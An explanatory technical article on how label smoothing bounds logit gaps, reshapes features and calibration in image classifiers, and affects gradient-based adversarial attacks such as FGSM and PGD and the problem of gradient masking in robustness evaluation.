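# How label smoothing changes logits, softmax outputs and input gradients, and what this does to gradient-based attacks

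## What are label smoothing, logits and input gradients?

Label smoothing is a way of training a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of classes. The usual training target for a photograph of a cat assigns probability 1 to "cat" and 0 to every other class. With label smoothing, the target might instead be 0.91 for "cat" and 0.01 for each of nine other classes. Engineers adopted label smoothing because it tends to make classifiers a little more accurate and less overconfident. It also alters how a classifier's output responds to small changes in the input, and people who try to fool classifiers rely on those responses.

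### One image through a ten-class classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, birds, cats and dogs. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the input x is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A neural network turns this list into ten scores, one per class, called logits and written z. Logits can be negative and need not add up to any fixed total.

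Suppose that a cat photograph produces a logit of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The logit gap, meaning the correct class's logit minus that of a given wrong class, is then 2 for "dog" and 5 for the rest. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

For the cat photograph, this gives 0.841 for "cat", 0.114 for "dog" and about 0.006 for each other class. These probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding 100 to all ten logits would not change them.

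Training needs a number that measures how far these probabilities lie from the target q, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σ_k q_k ln p_k

The ordinary target is the one-hot label e_y, with a 1 in the position of the correct class y and 0 elsewhere. Only the term for class y remains, so the loss is −ln p_y, or 0.173 for the cat photograph. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over the training images.

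### The softened target, and two ways of writing it

Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, introduced label smoothing while improving an image classifier called Inception. They mixed the one-hot label with a fixed distribution over the classes, in their experiments the uniform one. With smoothing strength α and K classes, the target is:

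q_k = 1 − α + α/K for the correct class, and α/K for each wrong class

This is like replacing some labels at random. With probability 1 − α the label stays the same, and with probability α a random draw from all K classes replaces it. The draw sometimes lands on the correct class again, which is why that class gets an extra α/K.

Szegedy and colleagues gave two reasons for smoothing the labels. First, a model that learns to put full probability on every training label may over-fit and do worse on new images. Second, one-hot labels encourage very large logit gaps, and a network with such gaps is slow to adapt because the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit, p_k − q_k, always lies between −1 and 1.

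For the cat photograph, the derivative under the one-hot label is −0.159 for "cat", +0.114 for "dog" and +0.006 for each other class. Training moves against the derivative, so it pushes the "cat" logit up and the other nine down. With α = 0.1, the derivatives become −0.069, +0.104 and −0.004. Training now pushes the "cat" logit up less strongly, and it pushes the eight unrelated logits slightly up because their probabilities are already below the target of 0.01. Doubling all the logits, to 10, 6 and 0, would cut the one-hot loss from 0.173 to 0.019 but raise the smoothed loss from 0.593 to 0.859.

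Published smoothing strengths need some care, because a second convention is in circulation. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, gave the correct class 1 − s and each wrong class s/(K − 1), so that the whole of s goes to the wrong classes. Setting the two targets for the correct class equal gives the conversion:

s = α(K − 1)/K

For ten classes it works out as follows.

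| α | s | Target for the correct class | Target for each wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The mismatch hardly matters at light smoothing with many classes. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) uses the second convention with the value 0.1 from the Inception work, and the exact equivalent for 1,000 classes would have been 0.0999. The mismatch matters a great deal at heavy smoothing with ten classes, because a strength of 0.9 in the first convention gives the correct class about twice the target of any other, while 0.9 in the second makes all ten targets equal, so they no longer identify the correct class.

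The programming libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow follow the first convention in their built-in loss functions (*categorical crossentropy* in TensorFlow). People who write their own loss functions don't always follow it. In *What is the formula for cross entropy loss with label smoothing?*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user compared their own loss function, written in the second convention, with the built-in one. Both were set to 0.1, and a reply told the user to change their function. All smoothing strengths below are values of α unless marked as s.

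The gains that made label smoothing popular are modest. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Szegedy and colleagues used α = 0.1 and reduced the share of images for which the network's first guess was wrong from 23.1% to 22.8%. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) collected similar results from other fields. A translation system's BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) rose from 25.3 to 25.8, and a speech recogniser's word error rate fell from 8.9% to 7.0% or lower. But accuracy does not always improve. In their own CIFAR-10 test, it was 86.8% without smoothing and 86.7% with it.

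Müller and colleagues found a clearer benefit in calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On ImageNet, label smoothing with α = 0.1 reduced their measure of the mismatch from 0.071 to 0.035.

### Gradients, Jacobians and norms

A derivative measures how fast one quantity changes when another moves slightly. A gradient collects the derivatives of a single quantity with respect to many variables. For instance, the gradient of the "cat" logit with respect to the photograph has 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value. A Jacobian stacks the gradients of several outputs as rows of a matrix. The logit Jacobian J_z of this classifier has ten rows and 3,072 columns.

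Training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights while holding the image fixed. An attacker holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the image, which gives an input gradient. The loss, each logit and each probability have their own input gradients, and a change in training can shrink one while another grows, so any claim about an input gradient must specify which quantity is being differentiated.

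The chain rule connects them. An attacker ordinarily uses cross-entropy with the one-hot label, even against a network that learned from softened ones, and the input gradient of that loss is:

∇ₓL = J_zᵀ(p − e_y)

The factor p − e_y is the residual, the softmax output minus the one-hot label. For the cat photograph, the formula gives −0.159 times the gradient of the "cat" logit, plus 0.114 times the gradient of the "dog" logit, plus small contributions from the other eight logits. A small input gradient of the loss can therefore come from a small residual, from small logit gradients, or from logit gradients that cancel one another.

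A norm measures the size of such a list with a single number. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value. If someone changes every colour value of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255, the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031, an ℓ2 norm of 1.74 and an ℓ1 norm of 96.4. The same change can be tiny in one norm and large in another, which helps explain why small changes to each colour value can mislead an image classifier.

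### How attackers use the gradient

An adversarial example is an input that is very close to a correctly classified one but is misclassified. Closeness is usually defined by a limit ε on the ℓ∞ norm of the change, which means that no colour value may change by more than ε. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes are enough. Over short distances, a network behaves roughly like a linear function. A linear function rises as far as the ℓ∞ limit allows when every input moves by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its derivative. The total rise is then ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. With n inputs and derivatives of average size m, the rise is εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even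 though no single input moves any further. In the earlier cat photograph, the cat–dog gap was 2. If the derivatives of that gap averaged only 0.025 in size, the linear estimate is that an attacker with ε = 8/255 could lower it by 2.4, enough to change the prediction from cat to dog.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, applies this reasoning to the loss in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

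FGSM gave a simple classifier of handwritten digits an error rate of 99.9% at ε = 0.25. But it uses only the gradient at the starting point to move the full permitted distance, even if the gradient changes along the way. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the best perturbation.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

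x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + η · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)))

Here η is the step size, and the projection Π brings any colour value that is more than ε from the original back to the limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) started the search at a random point inside the permitted region instead of at the original image.

They also tested how much the starting point mattered by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images from CIFAR-10 and the digit collection MNIST. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From results like these, they conjectured that no attack using only the loss's input gradients would do much better than PGD, though they had tested only ordinary networks and networks trained on adversarial examples. PGD nevertheless became the usual attack for testing robustness, and *Adversarial Robustness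 of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack.

FGSM and PGD are normally white-box attacks, meaning the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients directly. In a transferred attack, the attacker crafts adversarial examples on a substitute network and tries them on the target. This works surprisingly often. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports fooling a commercial classifier from Amazon on 96.19% of examples and one from Google on 88.94%, with 800 queries to the target model.

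### Robust accuracy and gradient masking

Researchers summarise such a test by its robust accuracy, the share of test examples that a network still classifies correctly after a stated attack of a stated size. This is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack of that size, because another attack within the same ε might have succeeded where the tested one failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) argues that a defender has to show that no working attack exists, since a single one refutes the defence.

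The bound can be very loose when a network shows gradient masking, meaning that its gradients fail to lead an attack to nearby inputs that the network misclassifies. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), where attacks transferred from a substitute network got past defences of this type. Masking can occur, for example, when a softmax output saturates. If one probability is so close to 1 that the computer's rounding erases the rest, the loss and its gradient can come out as zero, which leaves a gradient-based attack with no direction to follow. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) lists masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective until someone breaks it.

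Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh in part. The defence of Mądry and colleagues, who trained their network on PGD examples, did not rely on masked gradients and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports a result that looks too good compared with that figure. A CIFAR-10 network trained on ordinary photographs with heavily softened labels (α = 0.9) and no other defence kept about 75% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255, but only 0.15% under a variant that picks its starting points differently and restarts 20 times. Both attacks were limited to the same ε, so adversarial examples existed that ordinary PGD mostly missed, even though it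 used the network's exact gradients.

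## How does label smoothing limit the gap between logits?

With one-hot labels, widening the gap between the correct logit and the others always lowers the loss. Label smoothing adds a term to the loss that grows with this gap, so the loss reaches its minimum at a finite gap.

### The one-hot loss has no minimum

Write M_j = z_y − z_j for the logit gap between the correct class y and a wrong class j. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction for class y by exp(z_y) turns the one-hot loss, −ln p_y, into a function of the gaps alone:

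L_hard = ln(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−M_j))

The cat photograph has one gap of 2 and eight gaps of 5, so the formula gives ln(1 + 0.135 + 0.054) = 0.173, the same loss as before.

The derivative of this loss with respect to M_j is −p_j. A softmax probability is never zero, so the derivative is always negative and a larger gap always lowers the loss. If all nine gaps are equal, the loss is 0.059 at a gap of 5, 0.0004 at 10 and 0.00000002 at 20. The benefit of widening the gap further shrinks quickly, which is why the logits of real networks stay finite. Their final size depends on how long training runs and on what else limits the weights.

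A linear classifier's logits are weighted sums of its inputs. If such a classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, training it on one-hot labels makes its weights grow towards infinity (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026, *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*).

### The smoothed loss has one

The ratio p_y/p_j equals exp(M_j), so −ln p_j = −ln p_y + M_j. The smoothed loss is an average of −ln p_k over all classes, with the target probabilities as weights. Those weights add up to 1, so the average contains −ln p_y exactly once, and each wrong class adds its own gap times α/K:

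L_smooth = ln(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−M_j)) + (α/K) Σ_{j≠y} M_j

The logit gaps for the cat photograph add up to 42, so with α = 0.1 the new term is 0.42. Doubling the logits doubles this term to 0.84. This increase is larger than the fall in the first term, so the smoothed loss went up.

Fu and colleagues write the loss in this form and differentiate it:

∂L_smooth/∂M_j = α/K − p_j

Training therefore widens a gap while the wrong class's probability is above α/K and narrows it when the probability is below. Fu and colleagues note that the derivative is zero at the optimum and that all the gaps would ideally equal one constant, but they don't write out its value. Setting the derivative to zero for every wrong class gives p_j = α/K, which leaves 1 − α + α/K for the correct class. At that point the softmax output equals the softened target. All the gaps are then the same, and their common value is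 the logarithm of the ratio between the two target probabilities:

M* = ln(1 + K(1 − α)/α)

The smoothed loss is a convex function of the gaps, so this is its only minimum. For ten classes and α = 0.1, the ratio is 0.91/0.01 = 91 and M* is 4.51. The cat photograph's "dog" gap of 2 is below M* and its other gaps of 5 are slightly above it, which is why training pushed the eight unrelated logits up. Even at the minimum the loss is 0.500, so a smoothed training loss that levels off well above zero doesn't mean the network has failed to fit its data.

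Even light smoothing limits the gap considerably, because M* grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Cutting α from 0.1 to 0.01 raises M* from 4.51 to 6.90, and a gap of 20 would require an α of about 0.00000002. M* falls to zero at α = 1, where all the targets are equal.

The limit also depends on the number of classes, and a given α allows a much larger gap between logits when there are many. At α = 0.1, M* is 4.51 for ten classes, 6.80 for 100 and 9.11 for 1,000, because the same share of the label is divided among more classes and each wrong class has a lower target. On ImageNet, α would have to be 0.99 to give the gap of 2.40 that α = 0.5 gives on CIFAR-10.

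### Predicted and measured logits

Fu and colleagues measured the range of logits in networks trained at nine smoothing strengths and without smoothing. The formula for M*, with K = 10, predicts the widths of these ranges well.

| α | Optimal gap M* | Measured logit range | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no finite optimum | −5.00 to 15 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 4.51 | −0.55 to 4.5 | 5.05 |
| 0.2 | 3.71 | −0.45 to 3.5 | 3.95 |
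| 0.3 | 3.19 | −0.40 to 3.0 | 3.40 |
| 0.4 | 2.77 | −0.35 to 2.5 | 2.85 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | −0.30 to 2.2 | 2.50 |
| 0.6 | 2.04 | −0.25 to 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.67 | −0.20 to 1.6 | 1.80 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | −0.14 to 1.2 | 1.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 | 0.78 |

With smoothing, every range is between 3% and 12% wider than M*. Some excess is expected because a range over many images includes some with gaps slightly above the optimum. Fu and colleagues call the ranges approximate and don't say which images they come from, so the small differences aren't worth interpreting closely.

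The measured ranges are also where one would expect, with the wrong logits just below zero. The loss determines only the gaps between logits. But the derivatives p_k − q_k sum to zero over the classes, so a step of ordinary gradient descent on the loss doesn't change the average of the ten classes' final-layer weights, which normally starts close to zero. If an image's ten logits average zero, the correct logit is 0.9M* and the wrong ones are −0.1M*. At α = 0.5, these values are 2.16 and −0.24, compared with a measured range of −0.30 to 2.2.

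As a second check, Summers and Dinneen plotted the logits of an 18-layer network trained with s = 0.75, using the original CIFAR-10 test images. The training targets of 0.25 and 0.083 have a ratio of 3, so the predicted gap is ln 3 = 1.10. The measured logits had a range of about 1.2, compared with about 20 without smoothing. The smoothed network's logits also fell more clearly into two groups, as expected if the correct class has one preferred value and all the wrong classes share another. Because these were test images, the small gaps evidently carry over to ordinary photographs the network has not trained on.

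### A penalty on the gaps

The loss is lowest when the gaps equal M*, but a network can still exceed this value. Suppose that all nine gaps of a training image are equal and α = 0.1. The loss rises from 0.500 to 0.599 if the gaps are 2 above M*, and to 0.775 if they are 2 below. Above M*, increasing all nine gaps by one more unit adds at most 0.09 to the loss, so a few training images with very large gaps raise the training loss only slightly.

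A network may also be unable to give every training image its optimal gap, because it uses the same weights for all of them. Beck and colleagues studied this compromise in linear classifiers and found that training with smoothing or a similar penalty pulled the logits into a cluster around the optimum. In artificial data where one input direction carried the label without noise, and with more training examples than input dimensions, all the logits converged to exactly the same value. With noisier data they stayed spread out, more so on test examples than on training examples.

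The loss sets a preferred gap only at the training points. Take a two-class problem with a single input number x, where the training examples of class A lie at x = 1 and those of class B at x = −1. With α = 0.1 and K = 2, the preferred gap M* is 2.94. A linear classifier has this gap at both training points if the logit of A minus the logit of B is 2.94x. At x = 5, the same classifier has a gap of 14.7 and puts more than 99.9999% probability on class A. An image that an attacker has altered slightly is also not a training image, and how its logits differ from the original's depends on the function the network has learned between and around its training points.

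Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, object to the form of the penalty. They measure gaps from the highest logit, which is the correct one whenever the network classifies the image correctly, and show that label smoothing approximates a linear penalty for making all the logits equal. The slope of a linear penalty is the same at every gap, so it works against the one-hot term even when the gaps are small and the network is barely distinguishing the classes. They replace it with a penalty that starts only above a chosen margin m:

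L = L_hard + λ Σ_k max(0, z_max − z_k − m)

Their experiments used λ = 0.1. With at least ten classes, this is large enough that the loss for a correctly classified image is lowest when the logit gap is exactly m, so the designer can set the gap directly instead of through α and K.

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) applies the same linear-penalty argument to language models trained to follow instructions. In next-token prediction, each token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary is a class. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, M* at α = 0.1 would be 13.7, so this much smoothing still allows very large gaps.

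The penalty has a different effect on training images the network misclassifies. If a wrong class outscores the correct one, its M_j is negative, and the term (α/K)M_j falls as the wrong class's lead grows. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) call this "error amplification" in *MaxSup*. They split the penalty into its parts and trained an ImageNet classifier with each part.

| Addition to the one-hot loss | Accuracy |
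|---|---|
| None | 74.21% |
| Label smoothing | 75.91% |
| Only the part for classes scoring below the correct one | 75.98% |
| Only the part for classes scoring above the correct one | 73.63% |
| MaxSup, which penalises the highest logit instead of the correct one | 76.12% |

The 73.63% figure probably overstates the harm. Label smoothing puts a weight of α/K on each class, but Zhou and colleagues used α/N here, where N is the number of classes scoring above the correct one. If three of 1,000 classes score higher, this weight is more than 300 times larger. In the full loss, the highest-scoring wrong class has a probability of at least 1/K, so its derivative α/K − p_j stays negative for any α below 1. Training therefore still reduces that class's lead, though slightly more slowly than with one-hot labels. This fits the finding that removing the harmful part from label smoothing raised accuracy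 by only 0.07 percentage points.

### Other ways to soften a label

Spreading the removed probability evenly is only one option. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, proved that every softened label amounts to the one-hot loss plus a linear penalty on the logits. Let the target be (1 − α)e_y + αq′, where q′ is any probability distribution over the classes. The loss is then:

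L = L_hard + α(z_y − Σ_k q′_k z_k)

The proof is to subtract the one-hot loss from the softened loss. Since −ln p_k equals ln Σ_j exp(z_j) − z_k, and every target adds up to 1, both losses contain the term ln Σ_j exp(z_j) exactly once. That term cancels, leaving only terms linear in the logits. If q′ is uniform over all K classes, the penalty is α times the difference between the correct logit and the average logit, which equals the earlier (α/K)ΣM_j.

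Goibert and Dohmatob give the removed probability only to wrong classes, so their smoothing strength corresponds to s. They also proposed three alternatives to the standard method.

| Version | Wrong classes that receive the share s | Penalty | Penalty for the cat photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | All of them equally | s × average gap | 4.67s |
| Adversarial | The lowest-scoring one | s × largest gap | 5s |
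| Boltzmann | All of them, with more for lower scores | s × weighted average gap | between 4.67s and 5s |
| Second-best | The highest-scoring one | s × smallest gap | 2s |

(The paper's own summary of the penalties prints those of the three new versions with the sign reversed, which would make large gaps lower the loss. Its theorem gives the signs used here.)

Adversarial label smoothing uses the worst-case label, which is the one with the highest loss for the network's current logits among all labels that leave at least 1 − s on the correct class. This label places the whole share s on the least probable class. Training recomputes it for every batch of images, which adds almost no computation. Goibert and Dohmatob compare the method to adversarial training, with the label altered instead of the image. The temperature in Boltzmann smoothing moves it from the adversarial version at zero to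 the standard version at infinity.

Second-best smoothing gives all of the smoothing probability to the wrong class with the highest logit, because an attacker who needs only any wrong answer can aim for the nearest one. This shrinks the gap between that class's logit and the correct class's logit.

Goibert and Dohmatob don't work out the optimal gaps for these versions, but they can be derived from the penalties. In the adversarial version, only the largest gap is penalized. For a given largest gap, the one-hot term is lowest when all the other gaps are equally large, so all the gaps are equal at the optimum. Each is ln((K − 1)(1 − s)/s), as in standard smoothing with the same s.

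Second-best smoothing, by contrast, limits only the smallest gap, which is the lead over the closest competing class. The optimum for that gap is ln((1 − s)/s), or 2.31 at s = 0.09. The loss keeps falling as the other gaps grow, so the overall range of logits has no finite optimum. Goibert and Dohmatob nevertheless found no major differences among the four versions when they attacked the trained networks.

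### Logit squeezing

Logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits themselves. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, arrived at it by accident. As a control experiment, they had trained networks to give similar logits to randomly paired images, and these networks turned out to be surprisingly hard to attack. They suspected that the pairing worked by making the logits small, so they tried penalising the norm of the logits directly. With the squared ℓ2 norm, the loss is:

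L = L_hard + λ Σ_k z_k²

The squeezing penalty also gives the gaps a finite optimum. If the logits average zero and there are ten classes, a λ of about 0.011 produces the same optimal gap of 4.51 as label smoothing with α = 0.1. But because the squeezing penalty is squared, it gets steeper as the logits grow. When all gaps are 20, increasing them by one unit adds about 0.40 to the squeezing penalty and 0.09 to the smoothing penalty. Squeezing therefore acts much more strongly than smoothing on the occasional image with extreme logits.

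Label smoothing limits only the differences between logits, whereas squeezing also limits their absolute size. Adding 100 to all ten logits of the cat photograph leaves the smoothing penalty at 0.42 but raises the sum of their squares from 34 to more than 100,000. Kannan and colleagues point out that label smoothing is compatible with very large logits as long as the resulting probabilities are smooth.

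Beck and colleagues argue that the choice of penalty has little effect on the accuracy of linear classifiers. The penalty mainly sets the size of the weights, and hence of the logits, while the direction of the boundary between classes depends mostly on the data. They prove this for Gaussian data and for exactly quadratic losses. They also trained a linear classifier on fixed image features from a neural network. Accuracy jumped once they added a small penalty, then changed little as they strengthened it. These experiments all used the squared-logit penalty, so only the theory supports extending the result to label smoothing, and it doesn't yet cover networks that learn their own features.

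## How does label smoothing arrange the classes inside the network?

At the optimum of the smoothed loss, all the wrong classes have the same logit. The last layer computes the logits from the network's internal representation of the image, so this pattern also affects that representation.

### From equal logits to equal distances

The layers before the last one turn an image x into a list of numbers h, called its features. An 18-layer residual network, a common choice for CIFAR-10, produces 512 of them. The last layer holds a list of weights w_k for each class, as long as h, and computes each logit as a weighted sum:

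z_k = w_kᵀh

Most networks also add a constant to each logit, which is equivalent to giving h an extra entry that always equals 1.

Müller and colleagues treat w_k as a template for class k. The squared distance between an image's features and a template is:

‖h − w_k‖² = ‖h‖² − 2z_k + ‖w_k‖²

The term ‖h‖² is the same for every class, and ‖w_k‖² usually varies little between classes. If the templates have equal length, the logit gap is half the difference between two squared distances:

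z_y − z_j = ½(‖h − w_j‖² − ‖h − w_y‖²)

For the cat photograph, the squared distance from the features to the "dog" template is 4 larger than to the "cat" template. For each of the other eight classes, the difference is 10, so the features lie closer to "dog" than to "airplane". At the smoothed optimum with α = 0.1, all nine differences are 9.02, so "dog" is as far away as "airplane". Müller and colleagues therefore argue that smoothing draws the features close to the correct template and equally far from all the others.

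The equal gaps imply the equal distances, but they don't imply that the features are close to the correct template, because the gaps fix only differences between squared distances. Ten classes have nine gaps, which constrain at most nine of the 512 directions in which the features can vary. Two cat photographs could differ greatly in the remaining 503 directions and still have identical logit gaps.

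### Three classes on a plane

To see the arrangement in real networks, Müller and colleagues picked three classes at a time, found the plane through the three class templates and projected the features of images from those classes onto it. They compared training on one-hot labels with training on labels smoothed at α = 0.1.

| Network and data | Classes | One-hot labels | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
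| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Airplane, automobile, bird | Distinct but broad clusters | Tight clusters in a regular triangle |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | Beaver, dolphin, otter | Broad clusters on a much larger scale | Tight clusters that spread towards the centre on validation images |
| Inception-v4, ImageNet | Tench (a fish), meerkat, cleaver | Broad clusters | Tight clusters |
| Inception-v4, ImageNet | Toy poodle, miniature poodle, tench | Neighbouring round poodle clusters, with a gradual transition towards the tench | Poodles along an arc, equally far from the tench template |

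Label smoothing changed the arrangement of the classes far more than it changed accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 72.7%, and on ImageNet it was 80.9% with or without smoothing.

These plots leave out most of the features. An image's position on the plane depends only on how h lines up with the differences between the three templates, and so on two logit gaps. The tight clusters therefore show the same thing as the equal logits, and they don't show whether the features as a whole have contracted.

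Placing all the classes equally far apart also requires enough dimensions. In a 512-dimensional space, at most 513 points can be the same distance from one another. Müller and colleagues note that their translation network has about 30,000 tokens and 512 features, so its templates cannot all be equidistant, although their plots still showed some of the same clustering.

### What the wrong-class logits lose

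With one-hot labels, wrong-class logits vary from image to image. One cat photograph may have a high "dog" logit and another a high "frog" logit, depending on what else the cat resembles. Label smoothing removes much of this variation on the training images.

The loss matters in knowledge distillation, where a student network learns from the output probabilities of a teacher network. Müller and colleagues trained a teacher on the MNIST digits with one-hot labels and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Its test error was 0.67%, and its student's was 0.74%. When they replaced dropout with label smoothing, the teacher's error fell to 0.59%, but the student's rose to 0.91%.

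That comparison changed two things at once, so their CIFAR-10 experiment is more informative. They trained ResNet-56 teachers at several smoothing strengths and had smaller AlexNet students learn only from the teachers' outputs. The teachers became more accurate up to α = 0.6. But their students did no better than an AlexNet trained directly on smoothed labels, and sometimes did worse. Students of one-hot teachers beat that baseline at every temperature tested. (The temperature divides the teacher's logits before the softmax, and a higher one makes the small probabilities more visible.)

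Müller and colleagues also estimated how much can be learned about which training image was used from the difference between its "airplane" and "dog" logits. They used 300 images of each class. The mutual information would be ln 600 (6.40) if every image had a different value, and ln 2 (0.69) if the value identified only the class. The estimate rose quickly early in training and then fell slowly, especially with smoothing, and late in training it stayed only slightly above ln 2.

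A teacher trained with label smoothing can still help distillation. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Chandrasegaran and others in which such a teacher notably improved distillation at a low temperature. Müller and colleagues kept the temperature at 1 for their smoothed CIFAR-10 teachers, so their result doesn't rule this out.

### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears in the last layer when training continues long after the network has learned to classify nearly all its training images. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, measured three parts of it:

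- **NC1:** the features of all images in a class shrink towards the class mean.
- **NC2:** the class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally spaced in angle. With ten classes, every pair is 96.4° apart.
- **NC3:** each class's weights point in the same direction as its mean features.

The NC1 score compares the spread within classes with the spread between them, using all the features:

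NC1 = (1/K) · trace(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Here Σ_W is the covariance matrix within classes, Σ_B is the covariance matrix between class means, and † marks a pseudo-inverse, needed because the class means span only a few directions. A score of zero means all training images of a class have identical features. For NC2, Guo and colleagues measured how far each class's average logits deviate from the ideal pattern, in which the correct logit exceeds every wrong one by the same amount.

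They trained networks for 800 passes through CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another set of photographs, without altering the images. Neural collapse occurred with both one-hot and smoothed labels. With α = 0.05, NC1 and NC2 fell faster and ended lower than with one-hot labels, while NC3 was similarly low for both. At the same level of NC1, the smoothed networks also had lower NC2, so their classes were more evenly arranged. Intermediate values of α produced more collapse than very small or very large ones.

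Guo and colleagues attribute the more even spacing to how each loss treats the wrong classes. For the cat photograph, the network puts 0.159 of the probability on wrong classes, most of it on "dog". If it spread this equally among the nine wrong classes, the one-hot loss would remain at 0.173, because it depends only on the probability of "cat", but the smoothed loss at α = 0.1 would fall from 0.593 to 0.521.

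The same study can be used to separate the scale of the logits from their pattern, because dividing all logits by a temperature changes only their scale. Guo and colleagues chose the best temperature for each network and measured calibration error before and after applying it.

| Data | One-hot | Smoothed | One-hot, rescaled | Smoothed, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.13% | 3.78% | 1.41% | 1.89% |
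| CIFAR-100 | 9.89% | 6.73% | 5.56% | 6.52% |
| STL-10 | 10.51% | 12.51% | 1.30% | 2.12% |

Once both networks had a suitable logit scale, the smoothed one was worse calibrated on all three datasets. Its advantage on the CIFAR datasets therefore came from smaller logits. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining disadvantage to excessive NC1. The features of misclassified test images gather around the mean of the wrong class, which makes the network confident in its errors.

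### When the features are free variables

To find the exact optimum, Guo and colleagues used the unconstrained feature model. It drops every layer before the last and treats the features of each training image as numbers that training can set freely. The only restraint is a penalty on the squared size of the weights, with strength λ_W, and of the features, with strength λ_H. With N training images, equally many in each class, and at least as many features as classes, the best arrangement is perfectly collapsed under either loss. Their solution gives the logit gap as:

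gap = ln(K/(α + β) − K + 1), where β = √(KNλ_Wλ_H)

Without the penalties, β is zero and the formula reduces to M*. The penalties therefore act on the gap exactly like extra smoothing. Even with one-hot labels the gap is finite, for example 6.90 for ten classes and β = 0.01. With α = 0.1 and the same β, it is 4.41. (If α + β reaches 1, all the logits are zero.)

In this model, the lengths of the weights and of the features are each proportional to the square root of the gap, so both become about 20% shorter when the gap falls from 6.90 to 4.41. Both lengths also decreased in real networks as Guo and colleagues increased α.

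The paper also offers an explanation for the faster training. Near an optimum, gradient descent tends to be slow when the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. The condition number measures this as the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero curvature. Guo and colleagues derive a condition number of K times the correct class's probability, both for changes to the weights with the features fixed and for changes to the features with the weights fixed.

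For ten classes, smoothing lowers the condition number only slightly, from close to 10 with one-hot labels to 9.55 with the α of 0.05 in their experiments. The curvature itself changes more. By their formulas, the smallest curvature is proportional to the gap times the probability of a wrong class. With β = 0.01, this product is 0.007 for one-hot labels and 0.030 for α = 0.05, so the slowest directions are more than four times as steeply curved. At a fixed learning rate, this is a more plausible reason for faster convergence than the small change in the condition number.

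The unconstrained feature model has no images and no function that maps an image x to its features h. It therefore has no input gradient and cannot be used to predict how a network responds when an attacker changes an image.

### Spread within a class

Zhou and colleagues measured how well 50-layer residual networks separate the ImageNet classes. They defined separability as 1 minus the ratio of the average distance between features within a class to the average distance across all images. They then trained a linear classifier on the features for CIFAR-10 to test how useful the features were for another task.

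| Training method | Within-class distance, validation images | Separability, validation images | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.331 | 0.445 | 81.4% |
| Label smoothing | 0.254 | 0.461 | 74.6% |
| MaxSup | 0.300 | 0.497 | 81.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 0.314 | 0.602 | 72.4% |

On new images, label smoothing reduced the within-class distance by 23%. It also reduced the overall distance by 21%, from 0.595 to 0.472, so the classes became only slightly more separable.

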